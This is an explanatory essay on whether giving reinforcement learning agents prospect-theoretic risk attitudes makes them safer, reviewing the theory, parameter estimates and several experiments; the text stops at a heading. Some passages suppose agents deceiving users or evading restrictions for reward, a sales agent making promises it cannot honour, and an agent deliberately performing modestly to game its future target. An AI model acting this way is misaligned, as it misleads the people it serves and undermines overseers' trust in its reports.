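# Whether prospect-theoretic risk attitudes make artificial agents safer

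## What an agent with human-like risk attitudes computes

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes, not how they should choose. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, feel losses more than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to rare, extreme outcomes. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed building agents that choose this way, in the hope that such agents will avoid rare disasters, respect their users' attitudes to risk and be easier for people to predict. Whether they would depends on how the theory's parts combine in an agent, since those parts can affect its choices in opposite ways.

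### Expected utility

CPT departs from an older theory, expected utility. An agent that follows expected utility assigns a number, called a utility, to every final outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Because it uses the probabilities unaltered, its attitude to risk depends only on the shape of its utility curve. If the curve is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. It ranks gambles by their average payoff alone, so a coin flip for $100 or nothing is worth exactly $50 to it. If the curve flattens as wealth grows (a concave curve), the agent is risk-averse, because winning a dollar adds less utility than losing a dollar takes away. For example, if someone starts with nothing and their utility is the square root of their wealth, the coin flip gives them a half chance of √100 = 10. Its expected utility is therefore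 5, the same as the utility of a sure $25, and this person would swap the flip for any sure amount above $25.

### Reference point, value function and loss aversion

CPT divides a choice into two stages. The person first forms a picture of the options and settles what counts as zero (the reference point), then values each option relative to it. The formulas cover only the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman concede that they have no formal theory of the first, so anyone who builds a CPT agent has to supply the reference point from outside the theory.

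The choice of zero, the point that separates gains from losses, matters a good deal. In one experiment, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The possible loss was $30 larger in the second gamble, and the median student wanted the possible win to be $62 larger before the two seemed equally good. The experimenters then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that no outcome was a loss. The worse outcome was still $30 lower in the second gamble, but the median student now wanted the better outcome to be only $29 higher. A shift of $70 would hardly affect the choices of someone who thinks in terms of total wealth.

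The value function turns gains and losses into subjective value. With the median estimates from 1992 it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar gained or lost matter a little less. This produces ordinary risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses. A sure loss of $50 has a value of −70.4, while half the value of losing $100 is −64.7, so the agent prefers an even chance of losing $100 or nothing to paying $50 for certain. The exponent bends the curve only slightly, and the factor of 2.25 has a larger effect in most everyday gambles. It makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of equal size, which is called loss aversion and puts a kink in the curve at zero.

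### Probability weighting

The other departure concerns the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two pairs of bets on the change in the Dow-Jones index from one day's close to the next. In the first pair, one option always paid $25,000. The other paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $25,000 otherwise. Most (68%) took the sure money. The second pair was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers took the sure money in the first pair and the $75,000 option in the second. This pattern is inconsistent with expected utility, because the two options in each pair pay the same when the index rises by less than 30 points, so that outcome shouldn't affect the choice. The small risk of getting nothing mattered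 much more when the alternative was certain than when both options were unlikely to pay.

CPT captures this with a weighting function that replaces probabilities by decision weights:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The median value of c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which gives two weighting curves, w⁺ and w⁻. Both are steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 13%, and a 5% chance of a loss gets 11%. A 95% chance of a gain gets 79%, and a 95% chance of a loss gets 85%. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may greatly overweight smaller probabilities or ignore them altogether, so the curves may not describe how people weigh very rare disasters.

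The word "cumulative" describes how the theory applies its weights. The original prospect theory of 1979 weighted each outcome's probability separately, which gives bad results when there are many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has twenty different prizes between $80 and $99, each with a 5% chance. If each 5% chance is weighted as about 13%, the weights add up to more than 2.6, and the theory values the gamble above a sure $100 even though every prize is smaller. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should never prefer a gamble that is less likely to reach some payoff levels and no more likely to reach any other.

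The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), computes decision weights from cumulative probabilities. The weight of a gain is w⁺(chance of this gain or better) minus w⁺(chance of something strictly better). The weight of a loss is w⁻(chance of this loss or worse) minus w⁻(chance of something strictly worse). The weights then sum to one for all-gain and all-loss gambles, and the theory respects dominance. CPT also overweights outcomes only if they are extreme as well as rare. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with twenty equally likely outcomes running from −10 to 180 in steps of ten. With the 1992 parameter values, the top outcome carries a weight of 13% and the bottom one 11%, while an outcome of 100, near the middle, carries only 2.5%, although each has a 5% probability.

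### One gamble from start to finish

Consider a gamble with an 85% chance of winning $10, a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 5% chance of losing $100. It pays $8.50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. A CPT agent, which chooses the option with the highest CPT value, evaluates the gamble as follows, with zero dollars as its reference point.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Decision weight | Weight × value |
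|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $50 | 10% | 31.3 | w⁺(0.10) = 0.186 | 5.8 |
| Win $10 | 85% | 7.6 | w⁺(0.95) − w⁺(0.10) = 0.607 | 4.6 |
| Lose $100 | 5% | −129.5 | w⁻(0.05) = 0.111 | −14.4 |
| Total | | | | −4.0 |

Declining the gamble has a value of zero, so the agent declines. It would even accept a sure loss of up to about $1.90 to get out of it. (The weights sum to 0.90 here. With gains and losses in the same gamble they need not sum to one, because the two sides have separate curves.)

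This refusal requires both loss aversion and extra weight on the rare loss's probability. With the value function but undistorted probabilities, the total is +3.1 and the agent accepts. With distorted probabilities but no loss aversion (a factor of 1 instead of 2.25), the total is +4.0 and the agent also accepts.

### The fourfold pattern

The same formulas can also make an agent reckless. Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford over three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble next to a series of sure amounts, then a finer series, to narrow down the sum the student found as good as the gamble. The table gives the median answers for four gambles and the values the formulas give with the median parameters.

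| Gamble | Average payoff | Median sure equivalent | Formula | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 | Cautious |
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 | Risk-seeking |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 | Risk-seeking |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 | Cautious |

The typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, as buyers of insurance do, and would refuse to sell a lottery ticket worth $5 on average for $10. The same student would rather risk an almost certain loss than pay $90 to avoid it. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. The stakes were hypothetical, but Tversky and Kahneman also report an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at the highest stakes, those students valued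 a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff.

A CPT agent is cautious in half of the pattern's cases and risk-seeking in the other half. Its behavior in a given job therefore depends on whether the possible outcomes are likely or unlikely, and whether they fall above or below the reference point.

The formulas closely match three of the four medians but give too low a value for the long shot. They do worse on even bets. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 if the possible gain was at least $202, but the median parameters imply a minimum of about $274. The parameters are medians of 25 separate fits, so any one student may not have had all of them.

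### From gambles to a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The total reward it collects in one episode is its return. Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) brings different returns on different runs. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest average return, which makes for a risk-neutral agent. Prashanth and colleagues, the first to combine CPT with reinforcement learning as far as they knew, put the CPT value of the return in place of the average. They treat the whole return X as one gamble and score a policy by:

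C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

Here P stands for probability, u⁺(X) is the value of the return when it is a gain (and zero otherwise), and u⁻(X) is the size of the negative value when it is a loss. The formula extends the calculation in the table above to a continuous range of returns. The chance that a positive quantity exceeds z, summed over all z, is its average. So if the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged and the value function is a straight line without a kink, the expression equals the average return. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reference point into the formula explicitly, as a number x₀ that the designer first subtracts from the return. In both papers the agent judges the final total as a gain or loss, rather than each reward along the way.

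To estimate the CPT value of a policy, the agent runs it many times, sorts the returns and weights each by its rank. With a hundred runs and the 1992 parameters, the best run gets a weight of 5.5% if it is a gain, and the worst gets 4% if it is a loss. An ordinary average would give each run 1%. A few unusual runs can therefore change the estimate a lot, and an accurate estimate takes more data. Under the bound that Prashanth and colleagues prove, halving the error takes nearly ten times as many runs with the 1992 curve for gains, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

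Changing the objective also changes what a good policy looks like. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a situation into the next reward plus the average value of the situation that follows. A CPT value does not split this way because the weight on each outcome depends on its rank among all possible final totals. Lepel and Barakat show that the best policy may need to track how much reward the agent has gathered so far, whereas a risk-neutral agent needs to know only its current situation and the time left. They also show that the best policy may need to choose randomly between actions, which a risk-neutral agent in a finite problem never needs to do. Under CPT, a mixture of two courses of action can be worth more than either one, because the mixture can include rare extreme outcomes that the weighting function inflates.

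### Having these preferences and modelling them

Prashanth and colleagues used a simulated road network as their test case, with an agent controlling the traffic lights. The reference point was the delay drivers would face if the lights ran on a fixed timer. Shorter delays count as gains and longer ones as losses, using the 1992 value and weighting parameters. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average CPT value across routes, weighted by how many people use each route.

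This controller is a CPT agent because it chooses by CPT value. The researchers gave it these risk attitudes to reflect how they believe road users feel about delays. A different controller could model road users as having the same CPT preferences but be risk-neutral itself, using the model only to predict what they will do. For example, it might forecast that drivers who are bound to be late on the safe road will try a risky short cut, and set the lights to reduce the average delay.

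The forecasting controller and the CPT agent would go wrong in different ways. If the theory misdescribes drivers, the controller makes poor forecasts, which more data can correct. In the CPT agent, the probability weights are part of the goal. It may correctly estimate an outcome's chance at 1% and still weight it as though it were 4% or 5%, and more evidence about probabilities won't change that. The proposals that matter for this question are about agents of this second kind, though the arguments for them often begin from the need to understand people.

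### Which humans, and which numbers

Lepel and Barakat take the value and weighting functions as known, from surveys, experts or earlier studies, and aim to align the agent with them. This relies heavily on the estimates being accurate. The most common choice for loss aversion is still 2.25, the median estimate from those 25 students, who had nothing at stake in their answers.

Much better evidence on the average now comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and finds a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Individual studies vary far more widely. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), the middle half of the estimates runs from 1.34 to about 2.4, with extremes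 of 0.04 and 23. The working paper also cites an earlier analysis that refitted one model to the raw data of 17 articles and found an average of 1.31.

Differences of this size can change the agent's decisions. In the gamble worked out above, with the other parameters kept at their 1992 values, the agent declines only if its loss aversion is above about 1.63. That threshold falls within the middle half of the published estimates.

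The other parameters are no more settled. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers. Its averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which imply noticeably more curvature than the 1992 estimate of 0.88. Its average for probability sensitivity, 0.68, is close to the 1992 figures. The method a study used to ask its questions predicted its results better than any other single characteristic, which is one reason to doubt that these numbers measure stable preferences. Even a long list of study characteristics left about half of the variation in curvature and nearly four fifths of the variation in probability sensitivity unexplained.

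Unequal exponents also make the loss aversion parameter depend on the scale of the outcomes, as Brown and colleagues point out. With exponents of 0.67 and 0.71, a designer who switched an agent's rewards from dollars to cents and left the other settings alone would make it about a fifth more loss-averse. The units make no difference when the exponents are equal.

Loss aversion also varies from person to person, and students, the usual research subjects, are a poor guide to everyone else. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) used real money to measure loss aversion in samples of the United States population, some 3,000 people in all. Roughly half were loss-tolerant, meaning that they gave losses less weight than gains. The shares were 57%, 47% and 55% in three rounds of measurement, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% among students who did nearly the same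 tasks. When offered an even chance to win $10 or lose $12, a bet that loses money on average, 60% of the general sample accepted, compared with 28% of the students. A general taste for gambling does not explain this, since only 39% of the general sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. An agent fitted to the median student would therefore turn down the $10-or-$12 bet for members of the public, most of whom would have accepted it.

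## The case for building such agents, and the tests so far

In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) make the most direct argument for CPT agents as a safety measure. They object that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximizes its average return, gives little weight to rare disasters and treats gains and losses of equal size alike. People, by contrast, give extra weight to rare but consequential events and judge outcomes in context, as gains or losses. CPT models both tendencies mathematically, so an agent that maximizes CPT value should share them. Markowitz, Chau and Wang suggest that this may prevent catastrophic outcomes in unfamiliar settings.

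An average counts a rare disaster in exact proportion to its size, so the claim in their slides that rare events have minimal impact on an average "regardless of consequences" needs qualifying. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 points lowers the average by 100 points. A risk-neutral agent neglects such a risk only if the designer has set the penalty too low or the agent has met too few disasters to learn from. Extra weight on rare events can make up for a low penalty, but it doesn't help with a disaster that never happens in training, because the agent estimates CPT value from the returns it has collected. If it learns from batches of 30 episodes, 97% of the batches won't contain a 1-in-1,000 event.

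The complaint about gains and losses has a similar limit, since a designer can already set the penalty for a collision higher than the reward for a delivery. CPT adds a reference point, so the same drop in total return counts more when it takes the agent from a gain to a loss.

The inference that agents with human risk attitudes would cause fewer disasters is the weakest step in the argument, because the fourfold pattern makes a CPT agent cautious in some jobs and reckless in others.

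Prashanth and colleagues offer a different reason, which is to protect against errors in the agent's estimates. In their example, one stock has a 0.1% chance of gaining $10,000 and another gains $11 for certain. A risk-neutral agent buys the sure gain, but if the true chance is 0.2%, the risky stock is worth nearly twice as much. They argue that CPT can allow for such mistakes because it inflates small probabilities. However, a CPT agent has the same problem at a lower probability. With the 1992 parameters, it buys the risky stock at 0.1% and switches to the sure gain only when the chance falls below about 1 in 18,000. A small error around that point would change its choice just as abruptly.

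### Three meanings of "safer"

These arguments mix several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Markowitz, Chau and Wang mainly claim that CPT agents will cause fewer bad outcomes, which researchers can test by counting them.

Prashanth and colleagues want a system whose results match the preferences of the people it serves, and testing that requires data on those people. Matching their preferences can also conflict with avoiding harm. For example, an agent that faithfully followed the preferences of the typical student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would take a gamble that would almost certainly lose rather than pay to avoid it.

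The remaining claim is that people should find an agent easier to predict if it handles risk as they do. Lalmohammed, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans*, expect agents that mirror human decision patterns to be safer and easier to interpret. To test predictability, researchers would have to ask people to predict an agent's choices, but the experiments that train CPT agents have measured rewards and collisions instead.

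### Other reasons to copy human biases

Some researchers want to give AI human biases mainly to limit its abilities, rather than to make it cautious. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrow the term "artificial stupidity" from the deliberate typing errors that make chatbots seem human. They propose limiting the computing power and memory of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks. They would also replicate some human biases in it, so that its abilities do not exceed people's by several orders of magnitude. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), a review of AI safety paradigms, quotes their reasoning that biases "can limit the AGI's intelligence" and keep it from behavior that might harm people.

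This reasoning doesn't apply to CPT, because loss aversion and probability weighting change what an agent aims for but not its memory, speed or planning ability. A highly capable CPT agent would pursue its goal as competently as a risk-neutral agent maximizes its average outcome.

In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) expect that machines collaborating with people will need to model, understand and possibly replicate human biases. This is closer to the predictability claim, although a machine can understand a bias without sharing it. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a review of the field, notes that some human shortcuts work remarkably well in certain domains, but warns that a machine that learns from people may mistake their irrationalities for their values and optimize for them. A designer who copies people's risk attitudes for the sake of fidelity therefore has to decide whether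 those attitudes are irrationalities or values.

### A robot in a crowd

Markowitz, Chau and Wang tested their argument in a simulation called CrowdSim, where a robot crosses a space while people walk through it. The simulated people try to avoid one another but cannot see the robot, so the robot must avoid them. A collision ends the episode. The researchers first trained a neural network in the conventional way, then retrained only its top layer or layers on a new objective. They compared three objectives: average return, CPT value and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average outcome in the worst x% of cases.

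The CPT robot moved more deliberately than the robot trained on average return and made more progress before a collision. It had fewer bad episodes, and its best episodes were only slightly worse. This result supports the argument, but *Deep CPT-RL* credits it in the abstract to "properly-configured" maximization of CPT value. The success therefore depended on a suitable choice of settings, and it doesn't show that parameters estimated from people would do as well. Loss aversion and extra weight on the worst episodes could each slow a robot down in a crowd, so its behavior alone doesn't show which mattered.

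### Human settings against pessimistic ones

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) later tested the human parameters separately from a setting chosen to be cautious. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI. A robot has 1,000 steps to reach goals, press buttons or push a box as many times as it can, among obstacles that move or get in the way. The researchers used two kinds of robot on each of the three tasks, for a total of six environments, and put a small fixed penalty on each collision or other mishap.

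In three of the environments they compared four training objectives. One was average return and another was a CPT objective with the 1992 parameters. The other two used a weighting curve that Wang proposed in 2000 for pricing insurance:

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η)

Here p is the chance of a return this low or lower, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With η = 0.5 the curve is pessimistic, giving the worst tenth of episodes 22% of the weight and the best tenth 4%. With η = −0.5 it is optimistic, and the two weights are reversed. Both versions use the rewards unchanged, with no reference point or loss aversion.

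With CPT's 1992 parameters, the worst tenth of episodes gets 17% of the weight if those episodes are losses, and the best tenth gets 19% if they are gains. (The paper's appendix swaps the two weighting exponents, which makes little difference.) Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2024) point out that CPT puts extra weight on both tails of the distribution, whereas CVaR and Wang's curve put it on one.

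The longer version, *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2022), gives the test scores. Each figure below is a mean over five training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Score | Trained on average return | Trained on CPT | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | Average return | 15.6 | 15.2 | 17.9 | 11.0 |
| | CPT value | 3.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
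| Pressing buttons | Average return | 11.5 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| | CPT value | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.2 | −2.6 |
| Pushing a box | Average return | 4.1 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| | CPT value | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | −0.2 |

The human parameters made no clear difference. The gaps between the agents trained on CPT and those trained on average return were smaller than the variation between training runs. The pessimistic agents did better than both groups on every score and incurred fewer penalties.

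The agents with pessimistic weighting also earned the highest average return. This is surprising if pessimism is only a preference, because an agent that had found the policy with the highest average return could not lose to another on that measure. The weighting must therefore have helped the agents learn, and not simply made them give up some reward for safety. Markowitz and colleagues think attention to bad episodes keeps an agent trying varied actions, so it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre policy. They add that exploration can't be the whole explanation, because a rival method explored more and did worse. The emphasis on poor episodes probably also directs learning to the situations the agent handles worst.

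The same comparison limits what the experiment shows about CPT, because the pessimistic agents scored higher on CPT value than the agents trained to maximize it, which were therefore far from the maximum. Lepel and Barakat also note that the training objective differs from the standard CPT value in where the value function enters. A better-trained CPT agent might behave differently, but nothing in this experiment suggests that the human parameters made an agent safer.

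Markowitz and colleagues then tested the pessimistic weighting, without CPT's value function, in all six environments. In five, it produced more total reward and fewer penalties than two standard risk-neutral methods, and a milder setting (η = 0.25) did so in the sixth. They found the approach most effective when it followed one human learning strategy, "emphasizing improvement on tasks where one is deficient". This rationale differs from the one in 2021, which was based on how people weigh gambles.

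### Obstacles on a grid

*Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger advantage for CPT agents. Its agents crossed a grid from one corner to the other, and each move went as intended 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 point for an ordinary square and, in the larger grid, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points for the four obstacles. The baseline was Q-learning, a standard method that learns the average long-run penalty of each action. CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic used CPT instead of the average. The table gives the average number of visits to each obstacle over 100 runs.

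| Obstacle | Cost per visit | Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| Second | 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Third | 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents used little of CPT. Every outcome was a cost, so there were no gains, and the researchers left out the loss-aversion factor. The exponent of 0.88, when applied to costs, makes an agent slightly risk-seeking, so only probability weighting could have made the agents more careful. The researchers also applied CPT to each move and its estimated consequences, whereas Prashanth and colleagues apply it to the whole return.

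Even probability weighting is a doubtful explanation for so large a gap. The Q-learning baseline lost about 300 points by visiting the obstacle with the smallest penalty thirty times, and a well-trained risk-neutral agent would have avoided that loss too. The CPT agents usually lost fewer points in total in this grid, although minimizing that total was the baseline's aim, so the baseline had probably not learned its task. The CPT methods also had an advantage unrelated to risk attitudes. Before each update they tried the chosen action many times from the same square and continued from the result that lost the fewest points, whereas standard Q-learning learns from one result at a time. The learning method clearly mattered a great deal, since CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic used the same value and weighting functions, yet one visited the first obstacle nearly 200 times as often as the other.

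Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that their agents behave more like a human user would in the same environment. They reason that a person might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle, which is plausible. But they collected no data from people, so the experiment did not test whether the agents' behavior is closer to a human's.

### Several agents at once

Lalmohammed and colleagues added CPT to a method that trains several agents together, and tested it on a game of tag, a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, and an auction. In tag, a pursuer with the 1992 parameters, which they label "extreme", learned more slowly, varied less and earned less on average than the baseline. In the landmark task, where they label the same parameters "moderate", the agents ended up covering about as much as the baseline. More loss-averse settings greatly reduced coverage because the agents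 would not risk approaching a landmark when another agent was nearby.

Even the runs with the 1992 numbers may not match human risk attitudes closely. For both games, the appendix also lists weighting slopes of 0.2 for gains and 0.8 for losses. If these slopes apply across the whole range, as they do in one of the paper's formulas, they multiply the weight of losses relative to gains by four, which raises the effective loss aversion from 2.25 to 9.

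It is also unclear how CPT affected the learning. In the paper's main equations, the CPT value of a batch multiplies the agent's whole policy update by a single positive number, which changes the size of the learning step but not its direction. Other passages also use CPT's value function in the estimates of future reward, which is a more likely source of the changes in behavior.

The auction gave the least reassuring result. Each bidder received a random private value between 0 and 100, and the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. CPT bidders with the 1992 parameters mostly bid near the maximum. They did well at first but later lost money on average. Lalmohammed and colleagues take this as a replication of human overbidding and attribute it to loss aversion and probability weighting. But a bid above the item's value can only lose money or win nothing, while a bid equal to the value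 never loses money. The lower bid is also better under CPT with zero as the reference point, so these agents had not learned to bid optimally by that theory.

### Losses and hand-made weights

In one simulation in the 2026 version of Lepel and Barakat's paper, CPT made an agent take more risk. Agents chose between a sure 2 points and an even chance of 5 or nothing, then between the same amounts as losses. An agent trained to maximize average return gambled for gains, where the gamble had the higher average, and took the sure loss. An agent with an ordinary risk-averse utility curve took the sure option both times. The CPT agent took the sure gain but gambled on the loss, accepting a worse average and the chance of a larger loss.

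Loss aversion has no influence on the second choice, because every outcome is a loss and the factor multiplies both options equally. The result depends on the curvature of the value function. Lepel and Barakat used an exponent of 0.6, which bends the curve much more than the 1992 estimate of 0.88. With the 1992 parameters, the sure loss has a value of −4.14 and the gamble −4.21, so the agent would narrowly choose the sure loss. With the average estimates that Imai and colleagues pooled, it would gamble. Two reasonable estimates from human data therefore lead to opposite choices, even in a test this simple.

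Other simulations in the paper use hand-made weighting functions. In one, an agent manages a home with solar panels and a battery, where selling too much electricity in the afternoon can mean buying it back at night. Over 10,000 runs, the risk-averse agent had the best worst-case results, the risk-seeking agent had the best top results, and the risk-neutral agent had the highest average. This clearly shows that weighting can protect against bad days, but the weights are far from human ones. One risk-averse function in the appendix gives the worst tenth of returns 55% of the weight, and a stronger one gives it 91%.

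Pessimism may also have made learning harder in one task, a simulated city whose central roads were fast but prone to congestion. Lepel and Barakat suspected that their strongly risk-averse weighting was hindering exploration, so they added a bonus for trying varied actions and, on the larger map, began with some risk-neutral training. Markowitz and colleagues had found that pessimism improved exploration in Safety Gym, so its effect may depend on the task and the learning method.

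### What a collision count can measure

A low collision rate is a good result only if the agent also does its job. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for driving, a baseline agent with a simple collision penalty had a fairly low collision rate of 0.083, but it completed only 26% of its route and covered about 14 meters per episode. Another baseline drove at 25 kilometers an hour and had a collision rate of 0.293. Neither was a CPT agent, but the agents that hung back from the landmarks show that strong loss aversion can lead to the same kind of inactivity. The crowd robot's extra progress before a collision is better evidence than a collision rate alone, because a robot that stood still would make no progress.

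Simulated collisions suit this kind of research because they are frequent, easy to count and limited in severity. An agent can have thousands of them in training and learn how likely each route is to cause one. If a real hazard has the same features, such as a warehouse robot bumping into shelves, the results may carry over fairly well. They are much weaker evidence about a disaster that an agent has never encountered, even though the hope in 2021 was for protection in unfamiliar settings. The Safety Gym agents faced the same kinds of robot, task and obstacle in testing as in training.

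The other limit concerns harms that the reward leaves out. Safety Gym records collisions but does not include them in the reward, so Markowitz and colleagues had to assign a penalty to each one before a risk attitude could have any effect on it. The same would apply to an agent that could get more reward by deceiving its user or getting around a restriction. If the reward doesn't include the harm, there is no loss for the agent to be averse to and no bad outcome for probability weighting to magnify. If deception makes a high reward more certain, a cautious agent may even find it more attractive than a risk-neutral agent would.

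## Losses, reference points and gambling to break even

Loss aversion is the part of CPT that most plausibly makes an agent careful. A risk-neutral agent takes any bet with a positive expected value, whereas the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study accepted a 50-50 bet only if the possible win was at least about twice the possible loss.

A CPT agent would show the same reluctance at work. Suppose a delivery robot knows a short cut that saves 10 minutes on 80% of trips and adds 30 minutes to the rest. The short cut saves two minutes on average, so a risk-neutral robot takes it. If the usual route is the reference point, the 1992 parameters give the short cut a value of −6.9, and the CPT robot stays on the usual route. Loss aversion would produce this refusal even without probability weighting, because the short cut's gains average 8 minutes per trip and its losses average 6, and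 the robot needs the gains to be about 2.25 times the losses.

This reluctance also protects against errors in the agent's estimates. When the possible win and loss are equal, a risk-neutral agent bets if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. With the 1992 parameters, a CPT agent bets only if it thinks the chance is at least 79%. Loss aversion alone would put the threshold at 69%. If both agents believe they have a 60% chance when the true chance is 45%, the risk-neutral agent takes a losing bet and the CPT agent doesn't. A CPT agent has to overestimate its chance by almost 30 percentage points before it accepts a bet that loses on average. But it also turns down many good bets, like the agents that hung back from the landmarks.

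### The same agent when it is behind

This all assumes that the agent starts at its reference point. Below that point, the value function is convex and the agent seeks risk instead of avoiding it. With the 1992 parameters, a CPT agent prefers a 50% chance of losing anything up to about 245 to a sure loss of 100, even though the gamble's average loss can exceed 120. Either the curvature of the value function or the low weight that CPT gives to a 50% chance would alone put the limit at about 220. Loss aversion plays no part when no outcome is a gain, so raising it from 2.25 to 10 would not change this choice.

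Suppose an agent has just lost 100 and is offered an even bet to win or lose another 100. If its reference point is still its wealth before the loss, declining means a loss of 100, which has a value of −129. Accepting will either recover the loss or double it to 200, which has a value of 0.454 × −238 = −108, so the agent accepts. If its reference point has moved to its present wealth, declining has a value of zero and accepting has a value of 0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −35, so it declines.

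With the old reference point, the agent would take this bet even with only a 37% chance of winning, although it would lose 26 on average. With the new one, it would require a 79% chance. The table shows how much the agent must be able to win before it will risk 100 at even odds, depending on its position relative to the reference point.

| Position before the bet | Smallest acceptable win |
|---|---|
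| 1,000 above the reference point | 140 |
| 100 above | 168 |
| At the reference point | 274 |
| 100 below | 74 |
| 1,000 below | 82 |
| Risk-neutral agent, anywhere | 100 |

An agent that is 100 down is also particularly drawn to bets that could bring it back to exactly zero. It values an even bet of 50 at −122 and an even bet of 100 at −108. It values an even bet of 200 at −130, which is slightly worse than not betting, because winning more than it had lost adds little value.

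If it loses the bet of 100, it is 200 down, and the same arithmetic makes a bet of 200 the most attractive. An agent that takes bets one at a time and never updates its reference point would therefore keep doubling its stake. It would usually win back its losses, but five losses in a row, a 1-in-32 chance, would turn a deficit of 100 into one of 3,200. This is a serious problem for the safety argument, because the agent is meant to avoid rare disasters and its betting would create one.

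The reversal applies only to some losses. When choosing between a sure loss and a gamble with the same average loss, the agent gambles only if the chance of the larger loss is above about a quarter. Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrate human attitudes with an example below this limit, in which people choose a sure $500 over a 10% chance of $5,000, but prefer a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to a sure loss of $500. The 1992 parameters imply the opposite choice in both cases.

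Whether a learning agent can chase losses also depends on what it evaluates. An agent that evaluates its total return, like those of Lepel and Barakat, can judge from its reward so far whether it is behind, so it may take more risk after a bad start than after a good one, even in the same situation. An agent that evaluates each move separately, like those on the grid, leaves out earlier costs, so it has nothing to win back. But the grid agents were always below the reference point, because their only outcomes were costs.

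### Where a machine's reference point comes from

People form their own reference points, which shift with experience. An artificial agent gets its reference point from its designer, who may not have thought of it as a choice. If nobody picks one, it defaults to zero on the reward scale. An agent whose rewards are mostly penalties is then usually in the loss region, and one whose rewards are all positive never incurs a loss, however badly it performs.

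A target or quota is another natural reference point. Suppose a sales agent has to make 100 sales by the end of the day. In the last hour, an agent with 60 sales is far below its target and will favor long-odds tactics, such as promising customers discounts it may not be able to honor. An agent with 110 sales has already passed the target and has much less reason to try them, even with the same customers and rules.

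A past peak would be a worse reference point. Results that fluctuate are usually below their previous best, so the agent would nearly always see itself as behind. If it used its present position instead, it would start every choice neither ahead nor behind.

When a reference point moves with events, the agent or someone else may also be able to influence it. If next month's target depends on this month's results, an agent that plans far enough ahead has a reason to perform modestly now so that ordinary results count as gains later. Someone who controls the target could raise it to push the agent into the loss region. These possibilities follow from the formulas, but they would be hard to detect in a test with a fixed reference point.

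### Adding a constant, or changing the description

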